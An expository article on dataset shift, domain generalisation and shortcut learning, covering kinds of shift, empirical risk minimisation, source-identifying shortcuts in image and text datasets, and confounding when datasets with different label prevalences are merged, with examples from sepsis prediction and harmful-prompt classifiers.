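# Domain generalisation and dataset shift: training and evaluating AI systems on data from different sources

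## Training data, test data and the ways they can differ

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Domain generalisation tries to train a model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a source not included in its training.

A well-documented failure in American hospitals involves a model that Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco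 and colleagues (2026) pooled three outside studies covering eleven sites and 922,754 patients, and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's reported range.

The causes are only partly known. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suspect that they include the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor and its developers' use of a non-clinical outcome label to check it. They also tested a second version, which was fine-tuned on each site's past patients before it went live. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Local data probably helped, but the second version is also a different type of model and addresses some of the old faults, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement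 came from local data.

An example pairs an input x (a patient's chart, a prompt) with a label y (sepsis or no sepsis, malicious or harmless). A distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair. A source is where a set of examples came from, such as a dataset, hospital, website or group of users. Papers also call a source a "domain", "environment" or "provenance", and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, treat a domain and its distribution as the same thing. Data are in-distribution for a model if they come from the same sources as its training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

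Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) note in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* that the field has no standard definition of an "out-of-distribution" example. They use the term both for whole test sets and for single documents, such as one in a language missing from the training data. Data from a new source can also look much like the training data and still reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which 204 image classifiers trained on the photograph collection ImageNet each lost more than 10 per cent of accuracy on a second collection, assembled in the same way a decade later.

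### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y ∣ x) = P(y) P(x ∣ y)

Let P be the training distribution and Q the target distribution, on which the model will run. The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y can be factored in two ways. P(X)P(Y|X) describes drawing an input and then a label for it, while P(Y)P(X|Y) describes drawing a label and then an input that goes with it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sets out the standard kinds of shift according to which of these factors differs between P and Q.

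Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same: Q(x, y) = Q(x) P(y ∣ x). *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the notion to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes an example from language models, in which a classifier of harmful prompts stayed fixed while the harmful prompts came from new datasets, in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. If "harmful" means the same thing in all of them, only P(x) has changed. The classifiers missed about 5 per cent of the harmful prompts overall, so a large change in inputs need not lead to many misses.

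**Label shift** changes how common each label is, while the inputs within each label look as they did before: Q(x, y) = Q(y) P(x ∣ y). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained when 0.1 per cent of patients had the disease and still in use during a winter outbreak. It is tempting to think that P(y ∣ x) stays put here, since pneumonia is still pneumonia. It does not. Suppose that 90 per cent of pneumonia patients cough and 10 per cent of everyone else does. At a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, Bayes's rule gives a coughing patient a 0.9 per cent chance of pneumonia; at a prevalence of 5 per cent the same cough means a 32 per cent chance. In general, with two labels, label shift multiplies the odds for every input by one constant:

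Q(1 ∣ x) / Q(0 ∣ x) = [P(1 ∣ x) / P(0 ∣ x)] × [Q(1) / Q(0)] ÷ [P(1) / P(0)]

The model therefore still ranks patients in the same order, and its AUC is unchanged. Its predicted probabilities are wrong, however, and so is any threshold based on them.

Test sets for language-model safety can be very unbalanced. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses one with 3,196 malicious prompts and 100 benign ones. The usual score in this literature is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious prompts that the classifier flags). A program that flags every prompt scores 0.985 on that test set, but would score 0.667 on a balanced one. The test set differs from the training data by more than label shift, a change in the proportions of the classes, because its attacks also follow strategies absent from the training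 data. Several of the simpler classifiers confidently labelled most of these attacks benign. Label shift alone cannot explain this, because changing the proportions does not make a classifier miss a larger share of attacks.

**Concept shift** is a change in what the label means, so that the same input should get a different label. In other words, P(y ∣ x) changes. González and colleagues also require P(x ∣ y) to change, which excludes label shift. One of their examples is a change in the threshold above which a continuous quantity counts as positive. For a language-model example, suppose two teams grade a model's replies for harm from 1 to 5, and one team calls a reply harmful from 3 upwards, the other from 4. Every reply graded 3 then has opposite labels in the two datasets, and no classifier given only the reply can be right on both. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*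 (2021), a thesis, describes the extreme case, in which the second dataset reverses every label of the first.

The thesis also lists sub-population shift, where the data come from a mixture of groups and only the proportions of the groups change. This happens when a chatbot gains many teenage users, even if no user changes how they write.

It is often impossible to tell from the data which kind of shift has happened. González and colleagues show that when no input occurs with both labels, a change in the labels' proportions meets the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift, so they add a condition to separate the two. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, data alone can never distinguish them, and one has to use knowledge of how the data arose. Lipton and colleagues take a rule of thumb from Schölkopf and co-authors that one should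 expect covariate shift when predicting effects from causes, and label shift when predicting causes from effects, as in diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. The rule is hard to apply to prompts, because an attacker's intent produces the text but an annotator produces the label by reading the text, so one could argue for either direction.

Real sources usually differ in several factors at once. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, attributes the popularity of the covariate and label shift assumptions to their intuitive appeal and ease of computation, and notes criticism that neither suffices for common tasks. In the sepsis example, prevalence ranged from 4.0 to 12.1 per cent across Patel and colleagues' eleven sites, which is a sizeable label shift. But label shift does not change the AUC, so prevalence alone cannot explain the fall to 0.65. Either septic and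 non-septic patients at the new hospitals differed from those in the training data, or "sepsis" was defined differently in the evaluation, or both.

### What ordinary training guarantees

Most models come out of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). What one would like to minimise is the expected loss on the distribution P,

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where f is the model and the loss ℓ measures how wrong its prediction is. Nobody can compute this, because nobody has P, only n examples from it. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set it out, ERM chooses the f with the smallest average loss on those examples:

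(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

With several sources, one pools all their examples and does the same.

If the training examples are independent draws from P and the test examples come from P too, there is a good reason to trust the result. The average loss of any one model on n examples approaches its expected loss as n grows. Choosing the best of many candidates on the same examples introduces some optimism, but a limited amount. For M candidates fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average and the expected loss of every candidate differ by at most

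√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n ).

With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.03, so the candidate that does best on the training data is within 0.06 of the best candidate available. Large neural networks have far too many possible settings for this bound to be informative, which is one reason to hold out a test set. For a single finished model tested on 10,000 fresh examples, the margin is about 0.014.

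All of this concerns P. On a target distribution Q, the loss is

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)],

and more data from P narrows the uncertainty about the first term while leaving the bracket untouched. A bound by Ben-David and co-authors from 2010, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite, limits the error on the test domain to the error on the training domain plus a measure of the divergence between the two. The full version has one more term, the combined error of the best single predictor on both domains. Under concept shift that term can be large however similar the inputs look.

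A test set held back from the training sources does not measure how well a system will perform on data from other sources. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a shared task on classifying language-model outputs as safe or unsafe, reports a supervised classifier that scored 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the shifted test set. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a smaller drop for a classifier of harmful prompts, which had an F1 of 93.1 in-distribution and 79.1 when trained on one safety dataset, Aegis, and tested on another, HarmBench.

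How much ERM's performance drops depends on the shift. Under covariate shift, P(y ∣ x) stays the same, so a model that had learned it accurately for all inputs would not be harmed by the change in inputs. In practice, models learn it poorly where training examples are scarce, and such inputs may be common in the target. One response is importance weighting, which gives more weight to examples that are more common in the target than in the training data. The more damaging problem is that ERM uses any feature that lowers the average loss, including shortcut features, which correlate with the label only because of how the training data happened to be assembled.

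### With and without data from the target

Domain adaptation and domain generalisation differ in the data available for training. In domain adaptation, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz define it, training uses labelled examples from one or more sources and unlabelled examples from the target. Domain generalisation uses labelled examples from several sources and no data from the target. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (2020) makes the same distinction, ruling out target data "either labeled or unlabeled". Many people also call it adaptation when a few labelled target examples are available.

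The first Epic model was used without local fine-tuning, so it faced a harder problem than the second version, which was fine-tuned on local records. Adaptation can involve very little target data. In one setting, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* uses a single harmful and a single harmless example in the target language to choose the classifier's threshold. Even this is adaptation, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method would work in a language for which nobody has any examples.

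Domain generalisation requires an assumption about what stays the same between the training and target data, because without target data a system can't learn how the two differ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still regard it as the best approximation to real prediction problems, where unforeseen differences are to be expected. That seems right for a filter against malicious prompts, because its developer can't collect next year's attacks. Researchers simulate this with leave-one-source-out testing, in which they train on all sources but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each source.

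### The measures

Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model labels correctly. It can hide poor accuracy on a small group, meaning the examples that share one source (or other attribute) and one label. Suppose a test set has 950 prompts from a large source and 50 harmless ones from a small source, and the classifier correctly labels 98 per cent of the prompts from the large source and 40 per cent of those from the small one. Its average accuracy is 95.1 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is at most 40 per cent. According to Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, work on sub-population shift mostly reports worst-group accuracy and work on domain generalisation mostly reports average accuracy, so headline figures from the two literatures are not comparable.

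The AUC is convenient for comparing sources because it needs no threshold and does not depend on prevalence. A deployed system does need a threshold, however, and its false positive rate, the share of negative examples it wrongly flags, then matters. Wong and colleagues set the threshold for the second sepsis model at each site to catch 60 per cent of cases. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, the threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with false positive rates of 17 and 4 per cent. Using either hospital's threshold at the other would have changed the system's behaviour considerably, which the AUC does not measure. Even with a false positive rate of 4 per cent, four in five alerts at MetroHealth were false, because sepsis was rare there.

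Monitors of language models have the same difficulty, since most of the text they check is presumably harmless. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) reports the AUC by default, but for very strong classifiers it uses a version computed only over false positive rates between 0.001 and 0.1, on a logarithmic scale.

Some of the classifiers in later sections are probes. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes a language model's internal activations as input rather than the text itself. In the notation of *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a language model with frozen weights turns a text x into a vector z, and training adjusts only the classifier that maps z to a label such as "toxic". An update to the language model can change z even when the texts stay the same, a kind of shift that does not affect a classifier of plain text.

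## How models learn to recognise the source instead of the task

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals. It did well on scans from those hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could make reasonably good guesses from the hospital alone, and it had learned little about pneumonia itself.

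### Why an in-distribution test cannot expose a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues explain such failures with nested sets of decision rules. Their toy example is a network that must tell stars from moons. In all the training pictures, stars appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right.

- The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever any pixel is white.
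- Within it are the rules that classify the training pictures correctly. Some of these overfit, which means that they fail on new pictures even from the same distribution.
- Within those are the rules that also classify new pictures from the same distribution correctly. One can go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
- The smallest set contains the intended rules, here the ones based on shape, which still work when the objects move or change size.

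A shortcut works on new data from the training distribution but fails outside it. The network in the example, which had three fully connected layers, learned to classify objects by their location. It did no better than guessing on pictures with the objects in other places.

An in-distribution test cannot show whether a model has learned the shape rule f or the location rule g if both rules give the same answer on every picture that the training distribution P can produce. In that case R_P(f) = R_P(g), and the two rules get the same score on any test set drawn from P, however large. A single picture of a star at the top left would distinguish them, but P never produces one. In real data, such rules usually disagree on some examples. Most photographs of cows show grass, for instance, but a few show a beach. A large test set will contain some of these exceptions, but too few to change the average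 accuracy much, which is one reason to report worst-group accuracy as well.

The two rules also fit the training data equally well, so something else must determine which one a network learns, and this is partly the network's design. A convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole picture. According to Geirhos and colleagues, collecting more data of the same kind helps little because even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

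### Predictive features and available features

Location and shape predicted the label equally well in the toy example, but the network used location. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this kind of result by distinguishing a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input).

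Their main experiment uses artificial data with two features, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s, and a label y of +1 or −1. Given the label, each feature follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. The predictivity of a feature is the chance that its sign matches the label:

ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)) = ½ (1 + erf(μ/√2))

The core feature always has a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut feature has 0.9 or less. The model does not receive these two numbers directly. Its input is a vector of 100 numbers,

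x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Raising α_s makes the shortcut feature take up more of the input without making it any better a guide to the label, so the ratio α_s/α_c controls relative availability. Hermann and colleagues also vary availability in another way, by passing a feature through random nonlinear layers that the model has to undo.

Researchers train a model on 3,200 examples, then have it classify a grid of 900 points covering all combinations of two features, a core feature and a shortcut. They score how far the model's answers follow each feature, from −1 (only the core feature) to +1 (only the shortcut). Some use of the shortcut can be sensible, because it also carries information, so they subtract the score of the statistically optimal classifier and call the remainder the shortcut bias.

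When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied too much on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and the bias was clear at a predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear models showed little bias, but adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to create it.

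The theory behind this concerns very wide networks with one hidden layer. Training such a network amounts approximately to fitting a weighted sum of certain fixed functions, the eigenfunctions of a kernel. Hermann and colleagues ask how the fitted function changes, apart from its overall size, if one rescales a feature. With a linear activation there is only one eigenfunction. Rescaling a feature then multiplies the whole fitted function by a constant, so its shape cannot depend on availability. With a ReLU activation, which replaces negative values by zero, their approximation gives two eigenfunctions, one linear and one curved. Rescaling a feature now changes the proportions in which the fitted function combines them. The function ends up more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

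a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂² > 0,

where a₁ and a₂ are the amplifications. For equally predictive features μ₁ = μ₂, and the more amplified feature always has more influence. A less predictive feature can make up for its smaller μ with a larger a. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to values of μ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so by this formula the worse feature gains the upper hand once its amplification is 1.24 times that of the better one.

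The formula gives the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative, so it is tiny for small rescalings. The proof also assumes small variances and a quadratic approximation to the ReLU kernel. Linear probes may still be biased despite the result for linear models, because their input comes from a nonlinear language model, which determines how strongly each feature shows up in the activations.

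The same bias appears with photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on bird photographs from the Waterbirds dataset, in which the background can agree or disagree with the type of bird. The bird had a predictivity of 0.99. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Removing patches of the background, or its colour, restored some of the accuracy. Because these changes leave the bird intact, the recovery is good evidence that availability matters outside artificial data.

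Geirhos and colleagues partly blame discriminative training, which uses any feature that separates the classes. Some researchers have therefore hoped that generative classifiers would do better. These model what the inputs of each class look like, P(x ∣ y), and pick the class under which the input is most likely. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) and a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time. The generative network did worse on the worst-performing group. A network that has to model the whole input must also model the spurious feature and any noise.

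They found the same with text when they rewrote film reviews so that 90 per cent of positive ones were in Gen Z slang and 90 per cent of negative ones in mock-Shakespearean English. On reviews whose style no longer went with the sentiment, worst-group accuracy was near zero for a generative classifier based on GPT-2 and about 27 per cent for a discriminative one based on BERT. GPT-2 and BERT are old models with different architectures, so the small networks are better evidence about generative training. But BERT also did very badly, and changing the training objective looks like an unpromising way to avoid shortcuts.

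### Training a classifier to name the source

If models can use the source as a shortcut, a model trained to identify the source directly should succeed. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested this with twelve collections of photographs used in object recognition research. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each collection and tested it on new ones. It identified the right collection for 39 per cent of images, compared with 8 per cent by chance, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images.

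Some of the classifier's success is unsurprising, because the collections had different purposes. Some contained more city streets and others more countryside, or professional photographs instead of amateur ones. To control for this, Torralba and Efros cropped images from five collections to show only the cars, then tested whether a classifier could still identify the collection. It was right 61 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The cars themselves differed between collections. Those in Caltech-101 mostly appeared from the side, for example, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

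Object classifiers also transferred poorly between collections. Classifiers trained to detect whether an image contained a car had a mean score (average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds) of 53.4 per cent when the training and test images came from the same collection, and 27.5 per cent when they came from different ones. Caltech-101 exaggerates the drop, because its images were so easy to classify that a classifier trained on them scored 96.9 per cent on the collection's test images. Still, for five of the six collections in this experiment, the classifier trained on the same collection scored highest.

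The signatures are still detectable in larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on three very large ones: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, a set of captioned images from the internet; and DataComp, which draws on the web archive Common Crawl. With a million training images from each, a modern network identified the source of 84.7 per cent of new images, against 33.3 per cent by chance. They then added three more collections and tested all twenty possible combinations of three from the six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8 to 92.7 per cent.

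Liu and He checked whether the network had simply memorised images by drawing three fake datasets at random from YFCC alone. When these were small, a network could learn the training images perfectly, but it scored about 33 per cent on new ones. With 100,000 images in each set, training failed. The 84.7 per cent accuracy must therefore come from something that images in the same collection have in common.

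They also tested whether the networks relied on low-level traces, such as those left by image compression. They trained and tested networks on images with changed colours, added noise, blur or reduced resolution. Accuracy mostly stayed between 75 and 81 per cent, though it dropped to 68.4 per cent at 32 by 32 pixels, and they concluded that the networks used more than low-level traces. Two other results fit that conclusion badly. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could study the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged only 45.4 per cent, while a network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 per cent.

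Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, take this contrast as a sign that the networks use something simpler than the content of the pictures, and suggest image size. The collections differ in original image size, and resizing an image to the standard 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on its original size. To test the idea, they gave three trained networks 1,000 synthetic textures that depict nothing. When the textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75 to 83 per cent of them to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, they assigned 49 to 57 per cent to CC. Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained networks only on the difference between each image and a resized copy. These networks scored 88 to 89 per cent, more than networks trained on the images.

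So the fact that accuracy survives blur and noise doesn't rule out low-level traces as the cause. It is less clear that the collections differ little in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three clusters using features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, and then matched clusters to collections in the way that gave the highest agreement. The match was right for 46.95 per cent of images, which they call near chance, although chance is about 33 per cent. Clustering also picks up only the largest divisions in the data, so it can miss smaller differences that a trained classifier would use. Saleknia and Sabokrou also shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it, which should remove much of the resizing trace, but the trained networks still scored 68 to 72 per cent.

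The dispute matters more for judging how well a collection represents the visual world than for understanding shortcuts, because a model can use a resizing trace as a shortcut just as well as a bias towards racing cars. If a model can name the source accurately, the data contain information that identifies it. Training on another task encourages a model to use that information only if the source also predicts the task's label, as often happens when people merge datasets.

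### Word overlap, negation and other shortcuts in text

In text, shortcuts often come from the habits of the people who wrote the examples. The best-studied case is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers wrote the hypotheses for the best-known datasets, and many of them wrote contradictions by adding a negation. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) recounts how two 2018 papers showed that classifiers could score well above chance from the hypothesis alone.

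Word overlap is another shortcut. When a premise entails a hypothesis, the two often share most of their words. But "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" also shares most of its words with "The actor encouraged the lawyer", and does not entail it. In 2019 McCoy and co-authors published HANS, a test set of such pairs. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) included HANS in Shortcut Suite, a collection of tests for language models. Three of the tests use pairs from HANS. In the first, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words; in the second, it repeats a contiguous stretch of the premise; and in the third, it repeats a complete clause. A negation test adds an irrelevant truth, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis of ordinary items, which leaves the correct answer unchanged.

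The table gives some of the results, in per cent, for models that answered directly and without examples in the prompt. Guessing scores 33 per cent on the ordinary and negation items, which have three possible answers, and 50 per cent on the HANS items, which have two.

| Model | Ordinary items | Same words, not entailed | Contiguous stretch, not entailed | Complete clause, not entailed | Negation added |
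|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 |

The stronger models had no trouble with simple word overlap, but even GPT-4 lost 31 points when a negation appeared. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped most models, though unevenly. GPT-4's score rose from 80.0 to 94.0 per cent on complete clauses but fell from 73.5 to 61.3 per cent on contiguous stretches.

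A model that always answers "entailment" gets every pair without entailment wrong, so a low score on these pairs does not prove that a model relies on word overlap. When the prompt included examples, ChatGLM3-6B, a small model, answered "entailment" for every HANS pair, which made it right on all the entailed pairs and wrong on all the others. It also scored close to chance on ordinary items.

All these models are now several generations old. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models, among them the recent Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, by deleting all the nouns from each item. "The actor encouraged the lawyer" becomes "The encouraged the", from which nobody can judge what follows. They then computed how much of its above-chance accuracy a model retained,

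R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s_pert and s_clean are the scores with and without the deletion and c is the score from guessing. They compared two datasets. MNLI has the cues described above, while for ANLI the annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left fewer cues to exploit.

When the input had no nouns, the seven models that answered directly retained 36 to 70 per cent of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI. Size made little difference, with OLMo 3 retaining 68 per cent on MNLI at 7 billion parameters and 70 per cent at 32 billion. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, retained 43 per cent on MNLI and 38 per cent on ANLI. Reasoning may reduce the effect of the cues, but this result comes from one model tested on 400 items per task.

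Deleting words also pushed some models towards a single answer, the same problem as with ChatGLM3-6B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 per cent of the MNLI items without nouns, and by raw accuracy it retained only 22 per cent of its performance. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they could by subtracting each answer's mean score over all items before choosing the highest-scoring answer. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure to 49 per cent.

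Another possible explanation is that the models had seen MNLI during training and recognised its items even without the nouns. OLMo's training data are public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a version of them for text from the two datasets. They found 21 per cent of MNLI's premises and over 70 per cent of the premises in the first two of ANLI's three parts. If this explanation were right, we would expect them to have found a larger share of MNLI's. They also made 80 comparisons between items whose premises they had found and other items. Only seven showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and we would expect about four to do so by chance.

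Their best evidence comes from 368 new items, based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not part of the test wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. When the researchers deleted the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style. When they deleted function words such as "not" instead, the advantage reversed. The comparison used only 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 written to avoid its cues, but memorisation doesn't easily explain the reversal. The cues still work on current models. This doesn't show that the models depend on them when the nouns are present, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis themselves think that such tests reveal more about the dataset than about the model.

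Multiple-choice tests can have a similar weakness. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a toolkit that looks for shortcuts by having three strong language models answer from the choices alone. Models did much better on the items they could answer this way, but slightly worse on the items the toolkit flagged as containing shortcuts. A correct answer without the question is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless one also looks at how the model reached it.

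A classifier trained to separate two kinds of text may learn to recognise their sources instead. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of true and fake news, adapts the hypothesis-only test by training classifiers on the articles' metadata alone. If these classifiers succeed, the collection needs scrutiny before anyone credits a model with detecting falsehood. The audit also cites Schuster and co-authors, who found that detectors based on writing style became much less accurate once an article's origin no longer indicated whether it was true.

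## Merging datasets and the correlation it creates between source and label

One hospital or website rarely supplies enough examples to train a good model, and positive examples may be especially scarce. People therefore merge datasets to get more data and to cover more kinds of patient, scanner or writer. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 study by Zech and co-authors in which a chest X-ray model trained on two sources had higher average accuracy and AUC on a test set containing both than a model trained on either one. But if the proportion of positive cases at each hospital is the same in the test set as in training, a model can raise both measures just by recognising the hospital.

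### A two-source example

Suppose sources A and B each contribute 1,000 items, and 80 per cent of the items from A are positive, compared with 20 per cent from B. In the merged dataset, an item's source helps predict its label, even though it can't separate positives from negatives within either source. A rule that labels everything from A positive and everything from B negative gets 800 items right in each source, so its average accuracy is 80 per cent. It gets all 200 negatives from A and all 200 positives from B wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0 per cent. If the prevalences swap at test time, the rule gets 200 items right in each source, and its average accuracy falls to 20 per cent.

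Real inputs also contain evidence about the task itself, and merging is riskier when the task is hard and this evidence is weak. Suppose a genuine sign of the positive label is correct for 75 per cent of items, whatever their source and label. If an item from A lacks the sign, its absence divides the odds of a positive label by 3. Those odds start at 4 to 1 for items from A, so a positive label is still favoured by 4 to 3. The most accurate classifier for the merged data therefore uses only the source. If the sign were correct for 90 per cent of items, its absence would divide the odds by 9, and the most accurate classifier would use only the sign.

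### Confounding by provenance

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, treat the source as a confounder, a variable that influences both the predictor and the outcome. Age is a confounder in studies of whether chronic kidney disease shortens lives, because older people are more likely to have the disease and also more likely to die. In a merged dataset, the source Z affects both the features X and the label Y:

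X ← Z → Y

The left arrow represents differences in the inputs, such as the standard headings in one hospital's notes, and the right arrow represents differences in prevalence. Ding and colleagues' diagram has a third arrow, from X to Y, because the model predicts the label from the text. They call the diagram non-causal; the words in a clinical note help predict drug abuse but do not cause it.

For two sources A and B, their formal statement of the problem has three parts:

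P_A(X, Y) ≠ P_B(X, Y)

P_A,train(X, Y) ≠ P_A,test(X, Y)

P_B,train(X, Y) ≠ P_B,test(X, Y)

According to the first, the sources differ, particularly in prevalence, which creates the correlation. According to the other two, each source's prevalence changes between training and testing, which makes the correlation harmful.

Ding and colleagues studied notes labelled for drug abuse. The label was positive for 41.1 per cent of 2,528 notes from the University of Washington and 19.8 per cent of 1,877 notes from MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients. They think the gap probably reflects how the notes were sampled, not how common drug abuse was in each place. If so, a model that learned this gap would make errors when either hospital used it on all its patients.

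They measure the link between source and label by the ratio of the two prevalences,

α = P(Y = 1 ∣ Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 ∣ Z = 0).

If Z = 1 stands for source A, α is 4 in the training data of the two-source example and ¼ after the swap. *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift* (Ding, 2024) defines provenance shift as a change in P(Y ∣ Z) between training and testing. In the example, each source undergoes label shift, but the merged data do not, because half of all items are positive both before and after the swap. Most positives come from A before the swap and from B after it, so P(x ∣ y) and P(y ∣ x) both change in the merged data. That meets the formal definition of concept shift, even though every item keeps its correct label.

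Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, split the shortcut into two steps. Let X⊥ be the parts of the input that do not depend on the label, such as a hospital's standard headings. Then

P(Y ∣ X⊥) = Σ_z P(Y ∣ z) P(z ∣ X⊥).

The second factor gives the probability of each source given the input, and the first converts the source into a prediction. If the headings indicate source A with 90 per cent certainty, the chance of a positive label is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent. After the swap, the headings identify the source equally well, but the correct figure is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26 per cent.

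Tan and colleagues ran the two-source example on real text. They sampled training sets in which one source was 20 per cent positive and the other 80 per cent, then tested the models on sets with these proportions reversed. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on the reversed test sets was 0.83 for detecting drug abuse in clinical notes, 0.51 for detecting hate speech and 0.37 for predicting patient deaths from hospital notes. A rule based only on the source would have scored 0, so the models had also learned something about the task. Even using the reversed test set to choose when to stop training did not close the gap with in-distribution performance.

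They also varied α in the test data and found that it predicted worst-group accuracy well (R² between 0.86 and 0.97), while in-distribution accuracy predicted it poorly. A developer who knows the source of each example can therefore test a model at several artificial prevalence ratios and estimate how it would perform at others. The experiments covered only two sources and two labels at a time, and only one direction of correlation in training.

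The diagram also suggests a correction. A model's ordinary prediction can be written as

P(y ∣ x) = Σ_z P(y ∣ x, z) P(z ∣ x),

where P(z ∣ x) lets clues about the source influence the answer. Backdoor adjustment, which Ding and colleagues adopted from Landeiro and Culotta, replaces it with P(z), the source's overall share of the training data. In practice, they gave a logistic regression the source as an extra input during training, then averaged its predictions over both possible sources at test time.

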